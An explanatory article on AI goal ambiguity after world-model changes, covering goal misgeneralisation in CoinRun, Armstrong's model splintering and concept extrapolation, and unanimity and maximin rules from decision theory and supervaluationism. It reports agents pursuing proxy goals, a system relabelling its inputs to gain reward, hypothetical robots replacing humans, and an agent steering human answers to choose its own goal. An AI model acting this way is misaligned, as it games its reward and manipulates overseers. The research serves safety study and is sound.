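# Restricting action to regions where rival goal interpretations agree

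## Goals that become ambiguous when the world model changes

An artificial agent that plans needs a way to predict the results of its actions and a goal by which to rank those results. Its builders state or teach the goal using the distinctions the agent can draw at the time. If the agent later draws finer distinctions, or meets situations its builders never considered, there may be several conflicting ways to apply the old goal. One proposal in AI safety research is that the agent should act only where all remaining interpretations of the goal agree. Elsewhere it should abstain, fall back on a default action such as doing nothing, or ask a person.

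An agent's world model consists of the features it distinguishes, the situations it considers possible, and its predictions about them. A goal is defined in terms of these features. It might reward the agent for every coin it collects, or penalise it for every death. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death to show how a change of model can make a goal ambiguous. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to measure and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

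The old definition is still clear in this example. But with modern medicine, a stopped heart no longer guarantees the other features of death, so anyone who wants to keep a rule against killing has to decide which of these features the rule was about. Other changes to the world model go further and remove the feature itself.

### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology, or world model. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each state of the old model but may assign none to the states of the new one, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, that model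 need not contain atoms. The goal could instead be defined over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the model, but de Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders care about the outside world, and an agent may seek to manipulate a signal that stands for it. He proposed a map $\phi$ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so that the new state takes the old utility of what it maps to, written $U \circ \phi$. This map is chosen together with a second one in the opposite direction, so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to be at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five cells. After ten runs of a simple search, the best map matched the ends of one corridor to the ends of the other, so the agent's new goal was the right-hand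 cell of the longer corridor. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it becomes intractable for large models.

The corridor example also shows how a goal can have several readings. The middle cell of the new five-cell corridor corresponds to the second old cell with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. This ambiguity did no harm because neither old cell carried any utility. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same map would have given the middle cell a utility of about one half, and the agent would have treated uncertainty about what its goal meant as half-success. Even for the actual goal, de Blanc allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stand one step short of the right end, which is where the old end lay counting from the left. An agent could average over such readings, as the map does, or keep them separate and look for what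 they have in common. The second approach requires each *candidate interpretation* separately, meaning each way of extending the goal to the new model that fits everything known about the goal.

### Underspecification and the CoinRun game

Goals learned from examples become ambiguous in the same way, even without a revolution in physics. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training source. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. This differs from the more familiar case in which the training data reward a mistake. For example, if doctors have inked markings around the skin lesions they judge cancerous, a classifier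 needs to use the ink to get the best score. Under underspecification, a predictor with the right structure may score as well as the others, but the training score gives no reason to pick it. D'Amour and colleagues looked for the effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. In all of them, choices as arbitrary as the random seed did not change ordinary test scores but did change how the predictors behaved on specially designed stress tests.

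The video game CoinRun has become the standard illustration of ambiguous goals. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal. Only the coin gives a reward, and the level ends when the agent takes it, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

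When every level has the coin at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn exactly the same reward. Generating more levels like these does not help, however varied their obstacles. The goals earn different rewards only when somebody moves the coin. The agent still sees the same sort of pixels as before, but the set of situations it faces has grown, and that is enough to make the goal ambiguous.

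In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin still had some influence, since even agents that had never seen it displaced in training missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would have. The researchers called this failure goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the ordinary kind in which an agent stops acting competently in an unfamiliar setting. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

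"Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well. To separate these two interpretations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A single trained agent therefore contained two different substitutes for the intended goal, and a list of interpretations containing only "coin" and "right" would have missed one. Retraining with new random seeds, which exposed so much variation for D'Amour and colleagues, would not have revealed the intended goal here because the misplaced behaviour was consistent across seeds.

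A candidate goal can cause trouble even if it does not fit the training data perfectly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data was enough to tell the goals apart, since apples had earned reward and shields never had, but an agent that overvalued shields still scored well enough in training.

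In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) have since quantified "well enough". Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the true goal from a substitute. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that training would accept pursues the substitute in full. In two of their three maze games, the failure persisted until separating levels made up about 10% of training; in the third, 1% was enough. As a remedy, they tried training with an adversary that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. This usually protected the agent at much lower values of $\alpha$, though in the most complex game one version did worse than ordinary training because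 its estimates of the shortfall were poor.

The remedy requires training on situations where the goal interpretations disagree before deployment, with a reward that is already correct in those situations. These conditions may not hold for an agent facing a new world model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and suggest that future work might treat the true goal as underspecified in the rare levels where interpretations disagree. The agreement proposal is meant for this situation.

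### The proposal in outline

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Reward splintering for AI design* sketches most of the method. The agent first looks for candidate reward functions that are simple to express and stay close to the given reward on the labelled data. Without some preference for simplicity, the candidates could include contrived goals such as "get the coin, except in level 100,001", which fits the training levels as well as any other goal does. With enough of these contrived candidates, no action would ever have unanimous support.

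Next the agent has to detect where the candidates agree. Write $V(R)$ for the most reward that any policy can expect to collect if $R$ is the true goal. Armstrong compares serving the candidates separately with serving a weighted mixture of them, which amounts to computing

$$\sum_i w_i V(R_i) - V\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i\Big).$$

The quantity is never negative, and it is zero when one policy is the best possible for every candidate. When the coin is at the end of the level, the quantity is zero for "coin" and "right". When the coin is halfway along, the agent can still satisfy both goals if it has time to touch the far wall and come back for the coin, but it has to choose between them if a drop is too high to climb back up. The same policy can therefore be best for two goals even when different states satisfy them.

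The next step is to restrict the agent's actions. The strict version confines the agent to the *agreement region*, the situations or actions that all the candidate interpretations evaluate the same way, within a stated tolerance. Armstrong's essay proposes a slightly looser rule that combines the candidates conservatively, for example with a softened minimum, which scores each outcome close to the lowest score any candidate gives it. This agent may still act where the candidates differ, provided the lowest score is high enough.

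At the edge of the region where the candidate goals agree, the agent can query a human. Ideally, it asks the question whose answer best separates candidates that fit well and are hard to satisfy together. In CoinRun, one bit of information is enough, and a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), gave an agent that bit. When the world model changes, the agent has to repeat the whole procedure, because candidates that used to coincide may now differ.

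The agent can cause such a change itself. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a toy system that learns its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once the system can alter the text, it can label an unsmiling face "happy". The expression and the word matched reliably only while the system couldn't change either.

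Learning more can also make goals less ambiguous. An AI that works as both police officer and social worker might have separate rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy, with no guidance for cases where they conflict. Armstrong points out that it could discover a more general feature, its programmers' approval, that includes both rewards as special cases and also covers the conflicts.

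### When the goal-giver has no settled view

CoinRun's designers know that they want the coin, so an agent unsure whether its goal is the coin or the wall can find out by asking them. Many goals are less settled. In one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was an error depends on whether its trainers meant "line" or "the yellow thing", and they may well have meant neither until the gem appeared.

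Armstrong's own example is happiness. Someone who cannot form new memories may smile and report being happy, and a program that endlessly prints "I am happy" may, in a sense, do the same. He would call the person happy but not the program, though he calls this a judgement call. The judgement matters when happiness is part of an agent's goal, because the agent may freely trade away the happiness of any being the definition excludes for other things. Societies have to decide such questions, and Franklin and colleagues observe that much of the legal work of parliaments consists of clarifying concepts when new situations arise.

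Whether people have a settled view matters most when the agent queries them. If they have none, their answer may depend on which question the agent asks, and an agent that can foresee the answers comes close to choosing its own goal and getting humans to approve it. Armstrong suggests using labelled examples to teach the agent to prefer questions that people do not regard as manipulative, but concedes that a sufficiently capable agent could influence those labels too. For less capable agents, he accepts that several extensions of a goal may be equally legitimate, in which case the agent should act on a conservative mixture of them and stop expecting to learn which is right. The agent cannot use the divergence measure to detect whether people have a settled view, because two candidates can be equally far apart whether the goal-giver firmly prefers one or has never thought about it.

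## What counts as agreement, and which actions it permits

Candidate interpretations can agree about an action in more than one sense, and the builders' choice of sense determines what the agent may do. The candidates are utility functions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ over the available actions, and $d$ is the default action.

- The candidates agree in *label* if they all put the action, or its result, in the same category, such as "happy" or "not happy".
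- They agree in *value* on action $a$ if their utilities lie within a tolerance $\tau$ of each other: $|u_i(a) - u_j(a)| \le \tau$ for every pair.
- They agree in *comparison* if $a$ does at least as well as the default under each of them: $u_i(a) \ge u_i(d)$ for every $i$.

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to make the staff happier. The agent has two candidate interpretations of happiness, what the staff report in a survey and what they feel. It can do nothing, make the ventilation quieter (A), provide free lunches (B), or pay bonuses for cheerful survey answers (C). The numbers below are invented and measure gains over doing nothing.

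| Action | Reported | Felt | Gap | Lower score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: quieter ventilation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B: free lunches | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| C: bonuses for cheerful answers | 10 | −5 | 15 | −5 | 2.5 |

With a tolerance of 1, value agreement admits only A and the default. Agreement in comparison, or unanimous improvement, also admits B, but it does not rank A against B, because B scores higher on reported happiness and A on felt happiness. Maximin and averaging, two familiar decision rules, don't require agreement. Maximin, which some planners apply to inferred rewards, selects A because its lowest score is the highest. Averaging selects C, because ten points of reported happiness outweigh the loss of five points of felt happiness. The agreement proposal is meant to prevent choices like C.

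Label agreement depends on the threshold the builders choose. If a gain of 0.5 counts as "happier", A and B both get that label under both interpretations. If the threshold is 1, B's label differs between the two. If it is 3, A does not count as making the staff happier under either interpretation, although it is an improvement under both.

Agreement in label or value also doesn't make an action permissible. Two interpretations agree perfectly on an action worth −5 under both, but the action is bad. A small gap doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since a coat of paint worth 0.4 under one interpretation and −0.4 under the other is within the tolerance. Value agreement does limit the damage, because an action that is no worse than the default under one candidate can be worse by at most $\tau$ under any other. Unanimous improvement rules out even that loss, but leaves the size of the benefit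 open. Free lunches might be worth 4 or 0.5, which matters if the agent must decide whether they justify their cost.

### Comparing utility scales

Felt happiness has no natural unit. If the builders multiply every number in that column by ten, an agent that cares only about felt happiness will still make the same choices, even between gambles, but an agent that has to combine the two columns may choose differently.

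| Rule | Original scores | Felt happiness × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value agreement within 1 | default, A | default, B |
| Unanimous improvement | default, A, B | default, A, B |
| Maximin | A | B |
| Averaging | C | A |

Only unanimous improvement gives the same answer. Averaging is especially fragile here, because it switches from C to B once the felt scores grow by more than about 9%.

There is also no obvious way to choose the right scale. The builders would get the factor of ten by making the best available action worth the same under each interpretation. They could equally well equalise the distance between the best and worst actions, which multiplies the felt scores by about 1.7. Maximin then picks A again, and averaging picks B. Both methods also depend on which actions are available, so removing an action that neither rule would have chosen can change the result. Without C, for example,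 equalising the best actions gives a factor of four, at which A and B tie under both rules.

Economists face this problem when they try to combine different people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy five reasonable-looking conditions at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen and others concluded that rankings alone contain too little information. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, likewise argue that the most promising way out is to use richer information than rankings that can't be compared between people. For rival interpretations of an instruction, the builders would have to supply that information, for example by stating how many survey points are worth one point of felt happiness.

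Maximin also depends on the zero point. If the builders add ten to every felt score, including the default's, maximin chooses C. Measuring all scores as gains over the default removes this problem. It also guarantees that maximin chooses an action that passes the unanimity test, whatever the units, because an action passes exactly when its lowest gain is not negative. A change of units can only affect which passing action maximin chooses, whereas it can lead averaging to choose an action that fails the test.

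### The unanimity rule in decision theory

The unanimity rule has a history in economics. Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on what may happen, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, formalized the distinction by dropping the completeness assumption that a rational person can always rank two options or call them equally good. Bewley's decision-maker has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them, so many pairs of options have no ranking. For such cases, Bewley added an inertia assumption that the person gives up the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it.

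A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), explains that inertia prevents a series of inconsistent decisions. In the office example, an agent without inertia might switch from A to C, because neither ranks above the other. It might then switch from C to the default, doing nothing, for the same reason, and end up worse off than with A under both interpretations.

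Bewley's decision-maker knows what they want and is unsure what will happen. The office agent may know exactly what will happen and be unsure what the manager wants. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, cover this second kind of incompleteness, in which a set of utility functions takes the place of the set of probabilities. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for a finite set of outcomes. If $p$ and $q$ are lotteries over outcomes $x$, and $U$ is the set of utility functions, then

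$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

Any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, apart from completeness, have this form. The main ones are transitivity and independence. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking.

The theory also explains why multiplying by ten did not affect the unanimity rule. Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if they generate the same larger set once one adds all positive multiples, sums and constants (and limits of these). Changing one candidate's units or adding a blend of existing candidates does not change that larger set. If the manager later decides that happiness is one part reported and three parts felt, every action that passed the test still passes. Such changes can alter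 the result of averaging. For example, if the search for candidates returns three near-copies of felt happiness and one of reported happiness, averaging them equally favours B instead of C.

Another well-known argument supports combining the unanimity rule with maximin. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) distinguish choices that a person can convince others are right from choices that others cannot convince the person are wrong. They model the first kind by unanimity over a set of probabilities, which leaves some options unranked against each other, and the second by maximin over the same set, which ranks them all. They require that maximin never overturn a unanimous verdict. They also need a condition called Caution, under which a person takes an option with a certain payoff over an uncertain one unless there is a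 conclusive case that the uncertain one is at least as good. They acknowledge that this condition is extreme, and that critics have often called it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case.

The argument carries over to rival goals only in part. Gilboa and colleagues use a single utility function throughout, so the worst cases under different probability distributions are in the same units. They also assume that the person can rank any two outcomes that are certain, which the office agent cannot do. With rival goals, the unanimity rule still works without further information, but maximin needs a common scale for comparing the goals.

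### Are goals like vague words?

Supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vague language, uses a similar rule. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it completely precise. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, "Herbert is bald" is true on some of these sharpenings and false on others, so the sentence is neither true nor false. If we treat candidate interpretations as sharpenings, "A is at least as good as doing nothing" is true in the office example, and the same claim about C is neither true nor false.

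Fine wanted to preserve the logical connections between borderline claims. When a blob is on the border between pink and red, neither "it is pink" nor "it is red" is true, but "it is pink or red" is, because every sharpening makes it one or the other. The same pattern in goals can stop an agent from acting. Suppose its only alternatives to doing nothing are C and a new option E, which lets people work from home. E lowers reported happiness by 5, because fewer people fill in the survey, and raises felt happiness by 10. C beats doing nothing under the reported interpretation, and E beats it under the felt interpretation. So "some action is better than doing nothing" is true under both, but the agent does nothing because neither action passes the unanimity test.

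Tossing a coin between C and E would pass, with an expected gain of 2.5 under each interpretation. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* likewise notes that a mixture of two options can beat the status quo when neither does so alone. But once the coin has landed, the agent faces C or E alone, and it must stop under the rule unless it committed in advance. A lottery can also let C through. A one-in-six chance of C, with A otherwise, has expected gains of about 3.3 and 0, so it passes. Builders who want to exclude C have to test each action separately.

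Fine distinguished vagueness from ambiguity, although he gave them similar truth conditions. He compared an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of one another, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it. Goals can be ambiguous or vague. CoinRun's designers meant the coin, so one of the agent's candidate goals is correct. Agreement among the candidates then protects the agent from choosing the wrong one, provided the correct one is on its list. Happiness is more like the unfinished picture. Agreement then means that the action will be an improvement however people complete the concept, as long as they stay within the range the candidates cover.

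The analogy also brings a problem, because "admissible" may itself be vague; Fine discusses borderline cases of borderline cases. Suppose the office agent's goal has a third interpretation, on which happiness includes long-term health and free lunches are worth −0.1. If this interpretation is admissible, B is forbidden however high it scores on the others; otherwise the interpretation has no influence at all. The boundary of the agreement region is therefore no sharper than the builders' idea of a reasonable interpretation.

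The larger difference is that a speaker can decline to say whether Herbert is bald, whereas an agent that declines to choose still gets the consequences of the default. Supervaluationism does not say how to act in such cases, and philosophers who accept it have reached conclusions quite unlike the unanimity rule. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* applies it to permissibility, so that an action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability function in a set, determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none, and indeterminate otherwise. If "permissible" means "best available", the result for the office agent is strange. C is best for reported happiness and A for felt happiness, so both are indeterminate. B is determinately impermissible because it is best under neither, even though it beats the default under both.

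Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers a selfish man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine. Omega will come out, and there will be no fact of the matter about whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can give up a party now to make Omega rich. Giving it up is worth 100 if they are the same person and −100 if they are not, while refusing is worth 10 if they are the same person and −90 if they are not. If identity depended on a fair coin, giving up the party would have the higher expected utility, 0 against −40. When identity is indeterminate, Williams says, there is no recipe for combining the values from the two cases.

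If refusing is the status quo, Bewley's rule makes Alpha refuse however large Omega's fortune would be. Williams objects that this treats indeterminate survival as non-survival. He turns instead to Caprice, which permits any action that is best on at least one sharpening. He then proposes his own rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, with odds that match the share of sharpenings favouring each action. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* argues that choices between conflicting values reduce to choices like Alpha's. In the office case, Randomize would have the agent pay for cheerful survey answers half the time.

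Supervaluationism defines what it means for all interpretations to agree, but the advice to keep the default when they disagree comes from Bewley's inertia. That advice makes sense when the default is acceptable to the builders. An office can go without free lunches while somebody clarifies the goal, but an agent flying an aircraft needs a better default than doing nothing.

### When several actions pass

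In the office, both A and B pass the unanimity test. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* points out that inertia does not determine which to choose in such a case. It mentions possible supplements, from rules that account for how today's decision affects later ones to picking some midpoint.

Without a common scale, the agent can still discard any passing action that another passing action beats under every interpretation. For example, cheaper lunches worth 3 and 0.4 would pass, but B is better under both interpretations. To choose between A and B, the agent could ask the manager or use maximin, which requires accepting somebody's choice of units. This is probably the safest place to accept one, because both actions improve on the default, and a poor choice gives up only 2 points of reported happiness or 0.5 of felt happiness.

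If each chosen action becomes the new status quo, the order of the offers matters. An agent that can do only A or only B at first will not later replace that action with the other. As long as the candidates stay the same, a chain of replacements cannot leave the agent worse off than when it started, according to any of them. But a sequence of separately approved actions may still lead to situations where the candidates disagree.

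The choice of default can matter as much as the list of candidates. If the office already subsidised lunches, worth 3 under the first interpretation and 0.8 under the second, and the default were to keep doing so, neither A nor B would pass. If the default were instead a plan to cut holidays, worth −6 under both, even the bonuses for cheerful answers would count as a unanimous improvement.

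## Model splintering and concept extrapolation

In the office example, somebody had already written down the two interpretations of happiness, but an agent whose world model has just changed has to come up with the possible interpretations itself. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, then an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a formal account of this step. He calls the problem *model splintering*, which happens when an idea that works in one imperfect model becomes ambiguous or stops making sense in the next.

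### From one model to the next

Armstrong writes a world model as $M = \{F, E, Q\}$. $F is the set of features, and $E$ is the set of environments, the situations (combinations of feature values) in which the model is supposed to hold. $Q$ is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others, so $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$ is the probability that the environment is in $E_1$ if it is in $E_2$. For the ideal gas law, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are the ordinary conditions under which the law is accurate, and $Q$ gives the temperature from the other three features.

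Armstrong wanted to compare one imperfect model directly with the next, without treating both as approximations to a perfect one. His reason was that an idealised agent can go through an ontological crisis without noticing. AIXI, a theoretical agent that spreads its beliefs over all the computer programs that might be producing its observations, would switch from classical to quantum physics by moving probability from some programs to others. It does that after every observation, so it would have no signal that this change was a reason to re-examine its goal.

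A new model $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$ is a refinement of $M$ if it covers the old environments and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To make "covers" precise, Armstrong uses a map $q$ from part of the new set of environments, $E^*_0 \subset E^*$, onto the whole of $E$. Every old environment then corresponds to one or more new ones. The map also translates the new predictions into the old terms:

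$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big).$$

If $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$, the new model is a refinement. For example, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the volume the molecules take up, which differs between gases. "One litre of gas" becomes one litre of nitrogen or one litre of oxygen, and $q$ maps both back to "one litre of gas".

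Now suppose the agent has a reward function $R$ on the old model. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ on the new features that satisfies

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0.$$

The equation fixes the reward only in environments that correspond to old ones. De Blanc's map gave every new state a utility, using a blend of old states where the match was uncertain. Armstrong doesn't specify the reward in the rest of $E^*$, and different refactorings can assign different rewards there.

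### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark and contain palladium. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow and contain vanadium. The old model has features only for colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. The new model adds shape and glow.

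Counting red objects is a refactoring of the old reward, and so is counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects. Any weighted sum of the four counts is also a refactoring if the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative. One of Armstrong's examples is the number of cubes, plus half the number of smooth objects, plus half the number of dark objects, minus the number of red objects. The table shows how much each object contributes to the total under each of the four counts and under this mixture.

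| Object | Red | Smooth | Cube | Dark | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

As long as the factory contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs, all the refactorings agree and the reward has not splintered, even though the agent can now describe it in many ways. The mixture is harmless too. If the agent sees only that an object is red, it can still infer from $Q$ that the object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube, so the total is correct. But an agent that could repaint the objects would gain reward under the mixture by painting every rube blue.

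Then Armstrong adds a single red, furred, dark cube to a factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. The cube counts under "red" but not under "smooth", so the two refactorings disagree about every environment that contains it. In the slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, he shows a less obvious case, a red, dark, furred egg with vanadium inside. Two of its features belong to rubes and three to bleggs.

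The definition so far admits too many refactorings. Suppose the extra object is an ordinary rube in every respect, palladium included. "Count the red objects, except that one" is still a refactoring, because the excepted object did not exist in the old model. Similar exceptions would make the reward splinter if the factory made one more rube, or if the training room stayed open for a few more seconds. The contrived goal about level 100,001 has the same problem, so Armstrong restricts the definition to *natural* refactorings. These must approximately match the old reward on $E^*_0$ and be simple to define from the new features. The reward splinters when two natural refactorings disagree by more than some tolerance on environments that could actually occur.

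Armstrong admits that the definition has many caveats. Both "simple" and "approximately" need a measure, so he suggests speaking of degrees of splintering. Simplicity also depends on which features the agent has. A rule that is short in terms of temperature may be long in terms of departures from standard temperature. The natural extension is not always the right one. One reader imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave those two alone, but a "natural" extension excludes such exceptions.

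In a more technical version, Armstrong says that a reward splinters whenever it has no *unique* natural refactoring, which includes having none. Under the agreement proposal, the agent has to treat an empty list of candidates as complete disagreement, because otherwise every action would trivially have unanimous support.

The order of the changes also matters. Suppose colour and shape always go together in training but not outside it. An agent that can see only colour leaves the training room, keeps counting red objects, and learns about shape only after its goal is settled. If it compares its latest model directly with the training model, it finds that "red" and "cube" were equally good interpretations of the goal. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to make this direct comparison each time it refines its model, which matters more when refinements are repeated.

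The direct comparison can also expose ambiguities that nobody knew about during training. If the agent discovers palladium and vanadium only after training, it can work out that every training rube contained palladium. If it then finds many rubes that contain vanadium, it knows that its training labels don't cover them.

### When to hold back

Many designs for cautious agents have a setting for how cautious to be. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random from some top fraction of its actions instead of always taking the best one. Armstrong objects that such settings give little guidance on when caution is needed, and proposes splintering as the trigger. The agent would become conservative when its reward has several natural refactorings that conflict, and very conservative when they conflict a lot. He would apply the same idea to broad prohibitions such as "avoid slavery". The agent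 would read them loosely near its training environment and more strictly as the world departs from it, until it has to satisfy something close to the strictest natural reading of "slavery".

These are also good moments to ask for feedback, since human answers are slow and expensive.

To measure how far a reward has splintered, the agent needs to weight the candidates. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives a candidate $r$ the weight

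$$f(r) = \exp\big(-d(r,R) - c(r)\big),$$

where $d$ is its distance from the given reward $R$ on the labelled data and $c$ is its complexity. These are the weights in the divergence measure described earlier, and once that measure passes a threshold, the agent treats the reward as significantly splintered. If two candidates fit the data equally well and one is ten units more complex, it gets about 1/22,000 of the weight. That makes contrived candidates nearly irrelevant to a weighted sum. A strict unanimity rule ignores the weights, so builders who want one need a cut-off below which they strike candidates off the list.

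In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong proposes a rule that applies before the agent reaches a situation where its goals are unclear. The rule automatically penalizes any situation in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. For example, slaves are usually unwilling, but someone could create a race of beings who want to be slaves. Once they exist, Armstrong sees no point in freeing them against their will, but thinks it would have been better to build robots that aren't conscious. Similarly, Armstrong considers meat grown in a vat better than Douglas Adams's talking cow, which was bred to want to be eaten. Distance alone doesn't trigger the penalty. A future with spaceships and today's morality is not ambiguous, but one populated by imperfect computer copies of people might be. The penalty also gives the agent a reason not to drift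 into ambiguity through a series of separately approved actions.

The penalty is a default that other preferences can outweigh. Armstrong accepts that it creates a bias towards the status quo, and gives sexuality and gender as cases where features that used to go together no longer do, and where people may, on reflection, be content with the change. A commenter worried that taking the bias to an extreme would permit only changes that make nobody worse off. Armstrong replied that it protects people's present values while the AI is learning them, and that the resulting values can still be traded off against each other. Another commenter thought the rule needed no special justification, arguing that if an agent is good at getting what it rates highest, overrating one strange situation is enough to bring it about, while underrating one only misses an opportunity, so the agent should guess low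 when in doubt. Armstrong later agreed.

### Preserving background features

All these rules depend on the agent noticing that its goal has become ambiguous, but a feature that never varied in training may not appear in the goal at all. Suppose builders train an AI to tell happy humans from sad ones. Everybody in the data is human, so being human makes no difference to the reward. The AI could replace people with smiling humanoid robots without losing any reward.

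Armstrong's remedy is to reward the agent for keeping the world similar to the training environments, by means of the term

$$R_M(e) = \log Q(e).$$

This is close to zero for probable environments and very negative for improbable ones. He suggests two ways to combine it with the training reward, $R_\tau$. One is the product $(\max R_\tau - R_\tau)\cdot R_M$, where the maximum is the highest reward on the training environments. As written, this formula fails in the case it is meant for. It is at most zero when the agent earns less than the training maximum, and exactly zero when the agent earns that maximum, however strange the environment. Robots that smile as convincingly as the happiest person in the data would incur no penalty. If they did better than that, both factors would be negative, and stranger environments would score *higher*.

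The other option, $R_\tau + \alpha R_M$, avoids this. Suppose an ordinary scene has a probability of one in a thousand and the robot scene one in a billion, so their natural logarithms are about −6.9 and −20.7. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot scene would need about 1.4 more reward than the ordinary scene to score higher, which is impossible if the reward runs from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it would need only about 0.14 more.

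Armstrong expects the term to be far too restrictive in its plain form. Every moment after training is unprecedented if the date is a feature. Any person unlike the people in the data is also unprecedented. He suggests adding examples that separate the important features, such as robots labelled as bad outcomes, and listing features that may vary freely, such as the date. Builders could also allow features that occurred together in training to occur separately. For example, a medical AI trained on healthy people could learn to treat brain activity as important even in a patient whose digestion has failed.

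The difficulty is that $\log Q$ measures how unusual something is, not how bad it is. Armstrong's example is a self-driving taxi that learns from trips to the airport. In every trip the passenger survived and the car was yellow, so nothing in the data makes a dead passenger worse than a repainted car. The builders have to tell the agent which background features matter, which means they are again supplying part of the goal by hand.

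### Extending the concept

An agent that follows these rules stays close to what its teachers already understood. Armstrong's larger aim is for the agent to extend its teachers' concepts correctly, which he calls *concept extrapolation*, or value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a value. He and Rebecca Gorman founded a company, Aligned AI, in 2022 to work on it. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA* (2022), Armstrong described value extrapolation as necessary and almost sufficient for alignment.

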